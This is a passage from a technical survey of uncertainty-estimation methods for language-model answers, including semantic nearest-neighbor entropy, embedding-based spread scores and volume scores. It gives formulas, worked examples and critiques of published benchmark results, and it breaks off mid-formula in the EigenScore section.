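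Two open-source libraries, LM-Polygraph and CVS Health's UQLM, include the method. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_density module* implements it for researchers who want to compare measures. CVS Health's *Semantic Density* demonstrates it in UQLM, which uses the method's original formulas but replaces diverse beam search with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, with five samples by default. A January 2026 version of UQLM lets users combine it with other scores, according to CVS Health's *Release Notes*.

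In the demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 54% of 200 short factual questions from the SimpleQA set. CVS Health chose a threshold of 0.61 using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Of the answers above the threshold, 76.5% were right, and 76.5% of the right answers were above it. This gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two figures) of 0.765. Accepting every answer would give an F1 score of about 0.70 if the second half is as hard as the whole set, so the gain is modest.

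Individual scores from the same run show where the NLI model can fail. The language model answered "2023" to a question asking for a year, and three of its five samples were "2022". SD still gave "2023" a confidence of 0.94. If the NLI model had judged the two years contradictory, a score that high would require "2022" to have at most a sixteenth of the weight of "2023", although the language model produced "2022" more often. More likely, the NLI model rated the years as nearly equivalent. "2023" happened to be right, so the score looks good in the evaluation. For another question, "BP and the U.S. Coast Guard" scored 0.98, but the right answer was the Coast Guard alone.

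Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, agree that a score should concern the answer the user sees, but they object to weighting references by likelihood. A model can give very different probabilities to two answers with the same meaning, so the weights partly reflect wording. The paper reports that methods that pool likelihoods over similar answers often do worse than the likelihood of a single answer. Its score multiplies an uncertainty computed from the displayed answer's token probabilities by that answer's average dissimilarity to $M$ equally weighted samples, $\frac1M\sum_i(1-g_{*i})$, where $g_{*i}$ is its similarity to sample $i$.

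They tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarization. The version that uses perplexity, the inverse of an answer's length-normalized likelihood, had a higher PRR than SE and the question-level version of Deg in all nine combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, its PRR was 0.571, compared with 0.397 for SE and 0.422 for Deg. Perplexity alone reached 0.532, so comparing answers added 0.039. The results show an advantage of scoring the displayed answer, but the main comparison doesn't include SD, so they don't settle whether equal weights are better than SD's.

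*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a second model to predict a density over meanings in a single pass, without sampling. The entropy of this density gives a score for the question before the language model answers, and the density at a given answer gives a score for that answer. Semantic Graph Density, a 2025 method whose formula appears in *SeSE* (2025), has a similar name to semantic density but gives one score per question, a weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of samples.

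The main limit of SD, as of all sampling methods, is that a model can be consistently wrong, and token probabilities don't help SD detect this. If every reference agrees with the scored answer, every similarity is 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights. Dividing by the sum of the likelihoods removes the difference between a model that gave all its answers a high probability and one that gave them all a low probability.

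Such cases are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that among questions with wrong or unsupported answers, the share whose samples all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Among questions whose samples all agreed, the median of an uncertainty score based on the likeliest tokens was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers scored below the median for right answers, so token probabilities would catch only some of these errors. The product that Vashurin and colleagues use can't detect them when the similarities are exactly 1, because its disagreement factor is then 0.

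## Semantic nearest-neighbor entropy: a soft maximum over similar answers

Semantic nearest-neighbor entropy (SNNE) again gives one score per question, and it needs no clusters, eigenvalues or token probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for full-sentence outputs, where most samples form their own clusters, so DSE stops varying.

SE averages the negative logarithm of each answer's cluster probability. SNNE keeps the average and the logarithm but replaces that probability with a sum of graded similarities.

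### Entropy from distances

The idea comes from statistical methods for estimating the entropy of a distribution from a sample of points in space. A 1997 survey by Beirlant and colleagues covers the early methods, including a family that uses only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbor.

Suppose $n$ points come from an unknown density in $d$ dimensions, and $R_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to the nearest other point. A ball of radius $R_i$ around point $i$ just reaches one of the $n-1$ other points. The density there is therefore roughly $1/(n-1)$ divided by the ball's volume, $v_dR_i^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Entropy is the average of minus the log density, which gives

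$$H_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((n-1)\,v_d\,R_i^d\big)+0.577.$$

The constant corrects the bias from relying on a single neighbor. For the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on a line, the nearest-neighbor distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the estimate is 0.59. If all the points move ten times further apart, the estimate rises by $\log 10$ to 2.89.

Devroye and Györfi (2022), in *On the Consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko Entropy Estimate*, prove that for points in a bounded region, and under a mild condition on the density, this estimate converges to the true entropy as $n$ grows. But it is a bad fit for sampled answers. For smooth densities, the error bound they cite shrinks like $\log n/n^{1/(d+1)}+1/\sqrt n$. With ten answers and 768-dimensional embeddings, $n^{1/(d+1)}$ is 1.003, so the bound guarantees practically nothing. A continuous density also rules out identical points, but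 language models often repeat short answers. Two identical answers are at distance 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

### The formula and the running example

Nguyen and colleagues replace the distance with a sum over all the answers:

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(s_i,s_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a graded similarity and $\tau>0$ is a scale that the user chooses. In their experiments $f$ is ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score from 0 to 1 that Qiu and Miikkulainen used to label answers, and $\tau$ is 1 by default. With ROUGE-L, the method needs no second neural network.

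The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a "soft maximum", because

$$\max_j f(s_i,s_j)\;\le\;\tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(s_i,s_j)}{\tau}\right)\;\le\;\max_j f(s_i,s_j)+\tau\log n.$$

For small $\tau$, the middle expression is close to the largest similarity in the row, that of the nearest neighbor. Nguyen and colleagues chose it to reduce the influence of outliers. They argue that every stray answer lowers an average similarity but hardly changes a maximum, as long as each of the other answers has a close match.

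For set A at $\tau=1$, the sum for "Paris" is $e^1+e^1+e^{0.8}+e^0=8.66$. The other rows work the same way:

| | Sum of exponentials | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | | |
| Paris | 8.66 | 2.16 |
| in Paris | 8.66 | 2.16 |
| near Paris | 8.17 | 2.10 |
| Oslo | 5.72 | 1.74 |
| **Set B** | | |
| Paris | 7.44 | 2.01 |
| in Paris | 7.44 | 2.01 |
| Rome | 5.72 | 1.74 |
| Oslo | 5.72 | 1.74 |

The logarithms average 2.04 for set A and 1.88 for set B, so SNNE is −2.04 for A and −1.88 for B. SNNE is correctly higher for set B, the more uncertain set, while DSE is 1.04 for both.

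SNNE scores are negative, and their range depends on the number of answers. Four identical answers score −2.39 and four unrelated ones −1.74. Ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten unrelated ones −2.46. Ten unrelated answers would therefore look more certain than four identical ones, so an SNNE threshold works only for the sample size it was set for.

At $\tau=1$, SNNE gives only weak protection against outliers. An unrelated answer adds $e^0=1$ to the sum and an identical one adds $e^1=2.72$, so nine unrelated answers outweigh one identical answer. If nine of ten samples are "Paris" and the tenth is nonsense, the mean similarity moves 20% of the way from complete agreement to complete disagreement, SNNE moves 17%, and DSE moves 14%.

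### DSE and SE as special cases

Nguyen and colleagues prove that SNNE contains DSE, as KLE contains SE. Let $f$ be $\tau\log(1/n)$ for two answers in the same cluster (including an answer and itself) and $-\infty$ for answers in different clusters. Then $\exp(f/\tau)$ is $1/n$ within a cluster and 0 across clusters, and the inner sum for an answer in cluster $C_k$ is $|C_k|/n$. Each cluster contributes the same logarithm $|C_k|$ times, so

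$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{M}|C_k|\log\frac{|C_k|}{n}=\mathrm{DSE}(x).$$

Their second theorem concerns a white-box version, WSNNE, which weights each answer by its normalized likelihood $w_i$, as SE does:

$$\mathrm{WSNNE}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(s_i,s_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

If $f(s_i,s_j)$ is $\tau\log w_j$ within a cluster and $-\infty$ across clusters, the inner sum is the cluster's probability, and WSNNE equals SE.

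Both proofs are correct, but they rely on impractical similarity functions. Both functions depend on $\tau$ and reach minus infinity, and the second isn't symmetric. A similarity score between 0 and 1 can't reproduce them, since at $\tau=1$ every unrelated answer still adds 1 to the sum. As with KLE, the theorems show that SNNE is more expressive than DSE, but they don't show that it detects errors better.

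### The weights are only in the outer sum

The second theorem has to put the likelihoods inside $f$ because WSNNE weights only the outer average. The inner sum counts every neighbor equally, however unlikely the model thinks it is. (In semantic density, by contrast, the weights belong to the answers that serve as references.)

This can move the score in the wrong direction. If "Oslo" in set A has a weight of 0.7 and the other three answers have 0.1 each, the model is more sure of one answer, and SE falls from 1.04 to 0.80. But WSNNE rises from −2.04 to −1.86, because "Oslo" has no similar neighbors and now dominates the average. Weighting the neighbors as well, with $w_j\exp(f(s_i,s_j)/\tau)$ in the inner sum, would give −0.65 for equal weights and −0.66 for the unequal ones, so the score would at least fall. That version would also reproduce SE with a simpler similarity function, 0 within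 a cluster and $-\infty$ across clusters.

In the printed definition of the weights, Nguyen and colleagues also write the probability of an answer as a sum of log-probabilities, which is negative. Taken literally, the normalized weights would favor unlikely answers. Two answers with average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −2 would get weights of 0.05 and 0.95, whereas normalizing the geometric means of their token probabilities gives 0.87 and 0.13. This is probably a slip of notation, since the paper calls the quantity a probability.

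### What the scale does

Nguyen and colleagues describe in words what happens when $\tau$ is very large or very small. The derivation below is not theirs, and it agrees with their description in only one of these two limits.

Start with large $\tau$. Then $f/\tau$ is close to 0 and $\exp(f/\tau)\approx 1+f/\tau$. The inner sum is about $n(1+\bar f_i/\tau)$, where $\bar f_i$ is the average similarity of answer $i$ to all $n$ answers, and

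$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)\approx-\log n-\frac{\bar f}{\tau},$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the whole similarity table. With a fixed number of samples, $\log n$ and $\tau$ are the same for every question, so the score ranks questions by mean pairwise similarity with its sign reversed. Nguyen and colleagues state this too, comparing SNNE at large $\tau$ to the degree score and to a plain average of word overlap.

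For small $\tau$, the fact that the inner sum includes $j=i$ becomes important. Every answer has similarity 1 to itself, so the maximum of each row is 1 whatever the other answers are. Let $m_i$ be the number of answers with similarity 1 to answer $i$, counting answer $i$. Every other term becomes negligible next to $e^{1/\tau}$, the inner sum approaches $m_i e^{1/\tau}$, and

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)\approx-\frac1\tau-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log m_i=\mathrm{DSE}_{\text{exact}}(x)-\log n-\frac1\tau.$$

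Here $\mathrm{DSE}_{\text{exact}}$ is DSE with one cluster for each group of exact matches. With ROUGE-L, an exact match means the same words in the same order. The limit is therefore a hard partition, stricter than the one SE uses.

An answer's smallest distance is always the distance to itself, which is 0 and carries no information, so as $\tau\to0$ the score depends only on the number of exact copies. Nguyen and colleagues instead write that a small $\tau$ emphasizes the smallest distance within a cluster and ignores all the others. With $f=\tau P(\text{entail})$, where $P(\text{entail})$ is an NLI model's entailment probability, $\tau$ cancels out of the formula and the score is the same for every $\tau$, but they write that SNNE then tends to an earlier measure, LUQ-Pair, as $\tau\to0$.

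The table shows where sets A and B fall at different scales, with 0 for four identical answers and 1 for four unrelated ones:

| $\tau$ | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| limit at 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| limit at infinity | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The two sets tie at the lower limit of $\tau$, as they do under DSE. At $\tau=1$ the gap between them is already about as large as in the mean-similarity limit, and at $\tau=10$ the result is barely distinguishable from that limit.

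The two ends can also disagree about which of two questions is more uncertain. Suppose that for the first question, a model gives one answer five times and a contradictory one five times. For the second, it gives one answer seven times and three different answers once each. DSE is 0.69 for the first question and 0.94 for the second, so it ranks the second as more uncertain. The mean similarities are 0.50 and 0.52, which rank the first as more uncertain. SNNE gives the same order as DSE at $\tau=1$ (−2.92 against −2.90) and the same order as the mean at $\tau=10$. If the user sees the most common answer, and samples are right about as often as they agree, the mean gives the better order, because that answer would be right about half the time for the first question and 70% of the time for the second.

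When $f$ is the cosine of two embeddings, $\tau$ has a simple meaning. For vectors of length 1 at distance $d$, the cosine is $1-d^2/2$, so

$$\exp(f/\tau)=e^{1/\tau}\,e^{-d^2/(2\tau)}.$$

This is a Gaussian of width $\sqrt\tau$, and SNNE is, up to a constant, minus the average log of a kernel density estimate. Semantic density adapts the same estimation method. At $\tau=1$ the width is 1, while two vectors with a cosine of 0 are only 1.41 apart, so each Gaussian covers most of the space.

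### Leaving each answer out of its own sum

The classical estimators don't compare a point with itself. Devroye and Györfi, for example, take $R_i$ as the distance to the nearest *other* point. Dropping $j=i$ from SNNE's inner sum would bring it closer to these estimators. At $\tau=1$ this gives −1.59 for set A and −1.33 for set B, so the two sets keep their order. The ranking of questions in the large-$\tau$ limit doesn't change either, because comparing each answer with itself adds the same amount to every question's mean.

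The small-$\tau$ limit does change, and its leading term becomes $-1/\tau$ times the average similarity of each answer to its nearest other answer, a real nearest-neighbor score. For the four answers of set A, the nearest similarities are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, averaging 0.7. For set B the average is 0.5. A serious weakness of such a score is that it can miss disagreement between groups of identical answers. If a model answers "Paris" five times and "Oslo" five times, every answer has an identical neighbor, so the leading term is the same as for ten answers of "Paris". Only the logarithm of the number of copies separates the two cases, and its share of the score shrinks as $\tau$ decreases.

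*When to Trust the Answer* (2025) uses the version without $j=i$, although it presents the formula as SNNE. It adapts the measure to questions about images from surgery. Its variant, QA-SNNE, gives each answer a weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\beta\alpha_i)}{\sum_k\exp(\beta\alpha_k)},$$

where $\alpha_i$ scores how well answer $i$ fits the question and $\beta$ sets how strongly the fit counts. An answer with a fit of 0.9 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.5 at $\beta=1$, and 55 times at $\beta=10$. The weights change the similarity matrix, and the soft maximum then works on the changed matrix. QA-SNNE thus weights answers by relevance, while WSNNE weights them by likelihood. Relevance and correctness are different things, however. Two wrong answers that name the wrong surgical instrument can both fit the question perfectly.

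### The original results

Nguyen and colleagues tested SNNE on six models and the same five question sets as Nikitin and colleagues. These are the average AUROCs over the five sets, including a baseline called LexSim that averages the word overlap between samples:

| Model | SE | DSE | LexSim | SNNE | WSNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
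| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

SNNE beat DSE on every model, by 0.01 to 0.04 AUROC. Its lead in AUARC was 0 to 0.03. Adding likelihood weights (WSNNE) raised AUROC by at most 0.01, so there is little reason to use them even when token probabilities are available. In a later independent test, McCabe and colleagues also found that SNNE did better than SE and DSE, though worse than several other measures.

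The gains were largest on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini and smallest on Llama 2 7B, which wrote answers about half as long. This fits the argument that longer answers break clustering, but the evidence is weak because answer lengths are known for only three models, which also differ in other ways. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped Llama 3.1 8B's SQuAD questions by number of clusters, SNNE beat SE in every group, with the largest gains where there were many clusters.

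The labels may also favor SNNE. An answer counted as right if its F1 score against the reference, a measure of shared words, was at least 50%. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "It was in Paris" shares one word out of four, scores 40% and counts as wrong. A model's answers to a question will tend to vary more in wording when they are sentences than when they are single words. ROUGE-L measures variation in wording, so SNNE could partly predict which answers the F1 rule rejects.

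The results on longer outputs are less open to that objection. Phi-3-mini wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, subject lines for emails, and translations of German and French sentences into English. Nguyen and colleagues graded them with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words and so gives credit for paraphrases. The PRR values are:

| Task and grading | SE | DSE | LexSim | SNNE | WSNNE |
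|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Summaries, BERTScore | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Translations, ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Translations, BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On summaries, SNNE's PRR is nearly twice DSE's, and the lead is just as clear under BERTScore. DSE does badly here, as expected when outputs rarely share a cluster. Translation allows less variation, and the gain is 0.05 or 0.06. All of these results come from one small model, whose summaries had an average ROUGE-L of only 0.11 against the references, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to models that summarize well.

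In another test, with Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, more samples improved SNNE, but at low temperatures the improvement stopped at around ten samples. SNNE did worse at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples vary too little, and at 2.0, where they vary too much even on questions the model can answer correctly. Nguyen and colleagues did not test outputs of several sentences, and they say mathematical expressions and code would need a different similarity function.

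### How much the soft maximum contributes

Nguyen and colleagues chose $\tau$ as the best of four values, and they report the results for each one:

| $\tau$ | Llama 3.1 8B, questions (AUROC) | Phi-3-mini, questions (AUROC) | Phi-3-mini, summaries (PRR) | Phi-3-mini, translations (PRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.634 | 0.631 |
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.636 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.635 | 0.632 |
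| 100 | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.635 | 0.632 |

Across a thousandfold change in $\tau$, the largest difference is 0.006, about the size of the variation that Nguyen and colleagues report for each score (0.002 to 0.005 on questions and summaries, and 0.016 on translations). They rightly take this as a sign of robustness. Nobody has to tune $\tau$, and picking the best value can't have inflated the results by much.

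SNNE's advantage over DSE may come from how it compares answers, not from how it adds up the results. All four settings in the sweep compare words, while DSE compares NLI labels. At $\tau=100$ the soft maximum has disappeared, and the score equals the mean pairwise ROUGE-L to within about 0.001, up to an additive constant and a scale factor. It still reaches 0.830 on Llama 3.1 8B, where DSE has 0.79, so practically all of the gain is available without any nearest-neighbor behavior. SNNE works equally well at $\tau=0.1$, where it mostly counts exact copies. "Paris" and "in Paris" have a ROUGE-L of 0.67, but each counts as only 0.04 of a copy of the other.

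The LexSim results don't fit this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues describe LexSim as an average of lexical overlap and name ROUGE-L as its similarity function, so on the same ten samples it should rank questions almost exactly as SNNE does at $\tau=100$. Yet on Phi-3-mini LexSim has an AUROC of 0.75 and SNNE at $\tau=100$ has 0.834, a gap twice as large as SNNE's lead over DSE on that model. On summaries, LexSim has a PRR of 0.58 and SNNE has 0.635. Something other than the formula must differ, perhaps the way the code prepares the answers before comparing them. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy.

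## Spread measured on embedding vectors: mean similarity, distance from the center and volume

At a large scale $\tau$, SNNE reduces to the mean word overlap between the sampled answers. Replacing word overlap with the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings gives the simplest embedding score. It needs a text encoder, which reads each answer once, but no clusters, token probabilities or NLI model. Other researchers measure how far the vectors lie from their common center, or the volume they span. Cosine scores and distance-from-center scores are nearly the same quantity, but volume scores behave very differently.

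### Mean cosine similarity

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, define semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU) as 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of different answers. For $n$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$,

$$\mathrm{SEU}(x)=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

If the similarity tables in the running example contain cosines, the six pairs in set A have cosines of 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.43, so SEU is 0.57. Set B has one pair at 1 and five at 0, so its mean is 0.17 and its SEU is 0.83.

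Grewal and colleagues tested SEU on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, with questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the FLAN collection. They sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.5 and labeled answers by the same lenient ROUGE-L rule as Qiu and Miikkulainen. SEU matched or beat SE and two entropies based on token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions they also chose, for each score, the threshold with the largest gap between the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong ones:

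| Model | Right answers accepted, SEU | Right answers accepted, SE | Wrong answers accepted, SEU | Wrong answers accepted, SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 76% | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 56% | 33% | 23% |

They conclude that SE overestimates uncertainty because it rejects more right answers. But SEU also accepts more wrong ones, so much of the difference comes from its more lenient threshold. A fairer comparison is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. This is higher for SEU by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07, a real but modest gain. Sampling five answers at a low temperature also puts SE at a disadvantage, because the answers can form only a few different groupings, which leaves few SE values to choose a threshold from.

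### The same number as a distance from the center

Scale every embedding to length 1, call the results $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and let $\bar u$ be their average. The squared length of $\bar u$ is the average of all $n^2$ cosines, including each answer's cosine of 1 with itself:

$$\|\bar u\|^2=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_j u_j\Big)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j.$$

The average squared distance of the answers from their center then follows by multiplying out:

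$$\frac1n\sum_i\|u_i-\bar u\|^2=1-2\|\bar u\|^2+\|\bar u\|^2=1-\|\bar u\|^2=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{SEU}(x).$$

With a fixed number of samples, the mean cosine and the mean squared distance from the center therefore rank questions identically and have the same AUROC. For set A, the squared distances are 0.175 for "Paris" and for "in Paris", 0.275 for "near Paris" and 1.075 for "Oslo". Their average is 0.425, which is three quarters of 0.57. For set B, the average is 0.625.

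### Predictive kernel entropy

Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, arrive at nearly the same score from a theory of prediction error that also covers images and speech. They start from the kernel score, a loss for a model that produces a whole distribution of answers. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent answers from the model, $y$ is a right answer and $k$ is a kernel, the loss is

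$$S_k=\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(Y,y).$$

The expected loss is smallest when the model's distribution matches the distribution of right answers. Gruber and Buettner prove that it splits into noise, bias and variance, as expected squared error does. Estimating the variance takes several trained models, so for a single model they use only one part of it, the predictive kernel entropy $-\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')$. They estimate this entropy as minus the average kernel value over pairs of different samples. With cosine similarity as the kernel, the estimate equals SEU minus 1.

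An estimate like this, unlike DSE, has no small-sample bias. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 unrelated meanings, the true mean similarity is 0.01, and the average over pairs of samples is 0.01 in expectation whether one draws two samples or fifty. SEU scores from different sample sizes are thus comparable, unlike those of KLE or SNNE. (The distance from the center is not, because of the factor $(n-1)/n$.)

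The theory gives weaker support for using the score to find errors. Suppose the kernel is 1 for the same city and 0 for different cities. A model that always answers "Paris" has a loss of −1 if Paris is right and 1 if it isn't. A model that answers "Paris" half the time and "Oslo" half the time has a loss of −0.5 if either city is right. Spreading out the answers lowers the loss if their average closeness to the right answer stays the same. Spread can signal errors only because, in practice, answers that disagree with each other are usually farther from the right one. Gruber and Buettner report a correlation of about 0.95 between the entropy and the loss, but its sign depends on the task. On question answering, higher entropy goes with higher loss, and they report that the entropy, computed on text embeddings, predicted performance on CoQA and TriviaQA better than existing baselines.

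Other kernels can replace the cosine. With the RBF kernel that Walha and colleagues use, the entropy at $\gamma=1$ is −0.46 for set A and −0.28 for set B, which ranks the sets in the same order as the cosine kernel does. At $\gamma=100$, their setting for lists in sorted order, the score counts only exact matches, so "near Paris" is no longer treated as similar to "Paris" and both sets score −0.17.

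### The radial dispersion score

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need* (a different group from the one behind SNNE), propose the radial dispersion score (RDS). It adds up the distances from the center without squaring them, and it measures each distance by summing the absolute differences over all coordinates (the $\ell_1$ distance):

$$\mathrm{RDS}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i-\bar u\|_1.$$

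Leaving out the square makes a stray answer count for less. In set A, "Oslo" makes up 63% of the total squared distance but only 43% of the total ordinary (Euclidean) distance. RDS should therefore react a little less to one stray answer than SEU does.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le argue for RDS on different grounds. The mean squared distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the vectors cancel and the center is at zero, for example when two groups of answers point in opposite directions. They claim that RDS keeps growing in such cases, and they prove that it is then at least $\sqrt n$, but a lower bound doesn't show that a score keeps growing. When the center is at zero, every answer is at a Euclidean distance of exactly 1 from it, so the Euclidean version is always $n$. The $\ell_1$ version still varies, but it depends on how the vectors line up with the coordinate axes, which is unrelated to meaning.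 Rotating all the embeddings together can change it without changing any cosine. For example, two opposed unit vectors in the plane have an RDS of 2 if they lie along an axis and 2.83 if they lie along a diagonal.

In practice the effect is probably small, because an encoder with 384 coordinates spreads its values over many of them and the $\ell_1$ distance is then close to a constant multiple of the Euclidean one. The test results fit this. Nguyen, Gupta and Le sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SciQ, a set of simple arithmetic problems and SVAMP. The published AUROCs, averaged over the models, are:

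| Score | GPQA | SciQ | Arithmetic | SVAMP | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Degree score | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Share of samples with the majority answer | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Mean squared distance from the center | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| RDS | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| RDS with likelihood weights | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

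RDS with Euclidean distances averages 0.782, between the squared version (0.776) and the $\ell_1$ version (0.789). All the versions score within about 0.02 of each other, and most of the gap to SE comes from comparing embeddings, whichever distance is used. Giving likelier answers more weight in both the sum and the center adds less than 0.01. On SVAMP, this weighted version scores exactly the same as the share of samples that agree with the majority answer, which is based on a hard partition. SVAMP answers are numbers, which are either equal or not, so graded similarity adds little there.

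These gaps are also close to the noise. With Falcon3 7B on SVAMP, RDS had an AUROC of 0.866 with 5 samples, 0.947 with 10, 0.913 with 20 and 0.934 with 40, and nothing about the method explains the fall of 0.03 between 10 and 20 samples. The paper also reports two AUROCs for the mean squared distance, 0.934 and 0.942, in what appears to be the same setting. The difference between them is more than half of RDS's average lead over the mean squared distance.

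### A single-pass version

All of these scores need several answers per question. Grewal and colleagues also built an amortized version of SEU (ASEU), for which they trained the language model to predict an answer's embedding while writing it. It is called amortized because the training does in advance the work that sampling would otherwise repeat for every question.

In ASEU, a small network maps the model's internal representation of the text to a Gaussian distribution over a vector $z$, which represents the meaning of the whole sequence. A second network uses $z$ to predict the embedding that an external encoder would assign to the sequence. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes Gaussians that are far from a standard normal. At test time, ASEU draws several vectors $z$ after each token and averages their pairwise cosine similarities. The score is 1 minus the median of these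 averages over the answer's tokens, adjusted for length.

Drawing many vectors takes almost no computation, so the language model runs only once. If the predicted Gaussian has mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $D$ directions, the expected cosine is roughly $\|\mu\|^2/(\|\mu\|^2+D\sigma^2)$. ASEU therefore measures the Gaussian's spread relative to its mean's distance from zero.

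Grewal and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions and the FLAN questions. ASEU had a higher AUROC than the length-normalized likelihood of the answer in all six combinations of model and test set. It generally fell short of ordinary SEU, though it came close with Mistral. ASEU requires access to the weights, and because fine-tuning changes the model, the score describes the fine-tuned model, not the original. To check the learned vectors, they compared "What is the capital of England?" and "What is the biggest city in the UK?" with a question about Australia's capital. The first two had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with each other, and each had 0.83 with the third. The first two share the answer London, but 0.83 is high for questions whose answers are different cities.

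### Volume, and what a repeated answer does to it

The volume scores use the determinant of the similarity matrix. If the unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the columns of a matrix $V$, then the entries of $V^\top V$ are the cosines between them, and the square root of the determinant of $V^\top V$ is the volume of the parallelepiped (a box with slanted sides) whose edges are the vectors. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta$ and the area is $\sin\theta$. Answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions and enclose little volume.

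If two answers are identical, the box is flat and the determinant is 0, whatever the other answers are. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, so every score of this kind adds a small constant to the diagonal. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, use

$$\text{Semantic Volume}=\log\det\big(V^\top V+\epsilon I\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(\lambda_i+\epsilon),\qquad\epsilon=10^{-10},$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues. (They first project the embeddings onto a few principal components, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most.)

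In sets A and B, "Paris" and "in Paris" have cosine similarity 1, so each matrix has one eigenvalue of 0, which contributes $\log 10^{-10}$, or −23.0. The other three eigenvalues contribute −0.3 for set A and 0.7 for set B. The totals are −23.4 and −22.3, so set B correctly scores higher. But if the similarity between "Paris" and "in Paris" in set B were 0.99, its total would be −3.9. That 0.01 change in the similarity of two answers with the same meaning moves the score 18 times as far as replacing "near Paris" with "Rome" does.

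The constant mostly determines the score on questions with short factual answers that the model knows, because samples of those answers often repeat exactly. Li and colleagues argue that the constant is harmless because it is negligible next to the largest eigenvalue and because exact repeats are rare in practice. But the determinant multiplies all the eigenvalues, and the constant replaces the smallest ones, so the largest is the wrong comparison. Their own examples of TriviaQA questions with the lowest volume also include exact repeats, with five samples of "Spain" for one question and five of "Italy" for another.

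EigenScore is an earlier score of the same kind, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compute from the language model's hidden states instead of an encoder's embeddings. They represent each answer by the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. With these vectors as the columns of $Z$, the score is

$$\frac1n\log\det\big(Z^\top J Z+\alpha I\big),\qquad\alpha=0.001,$$

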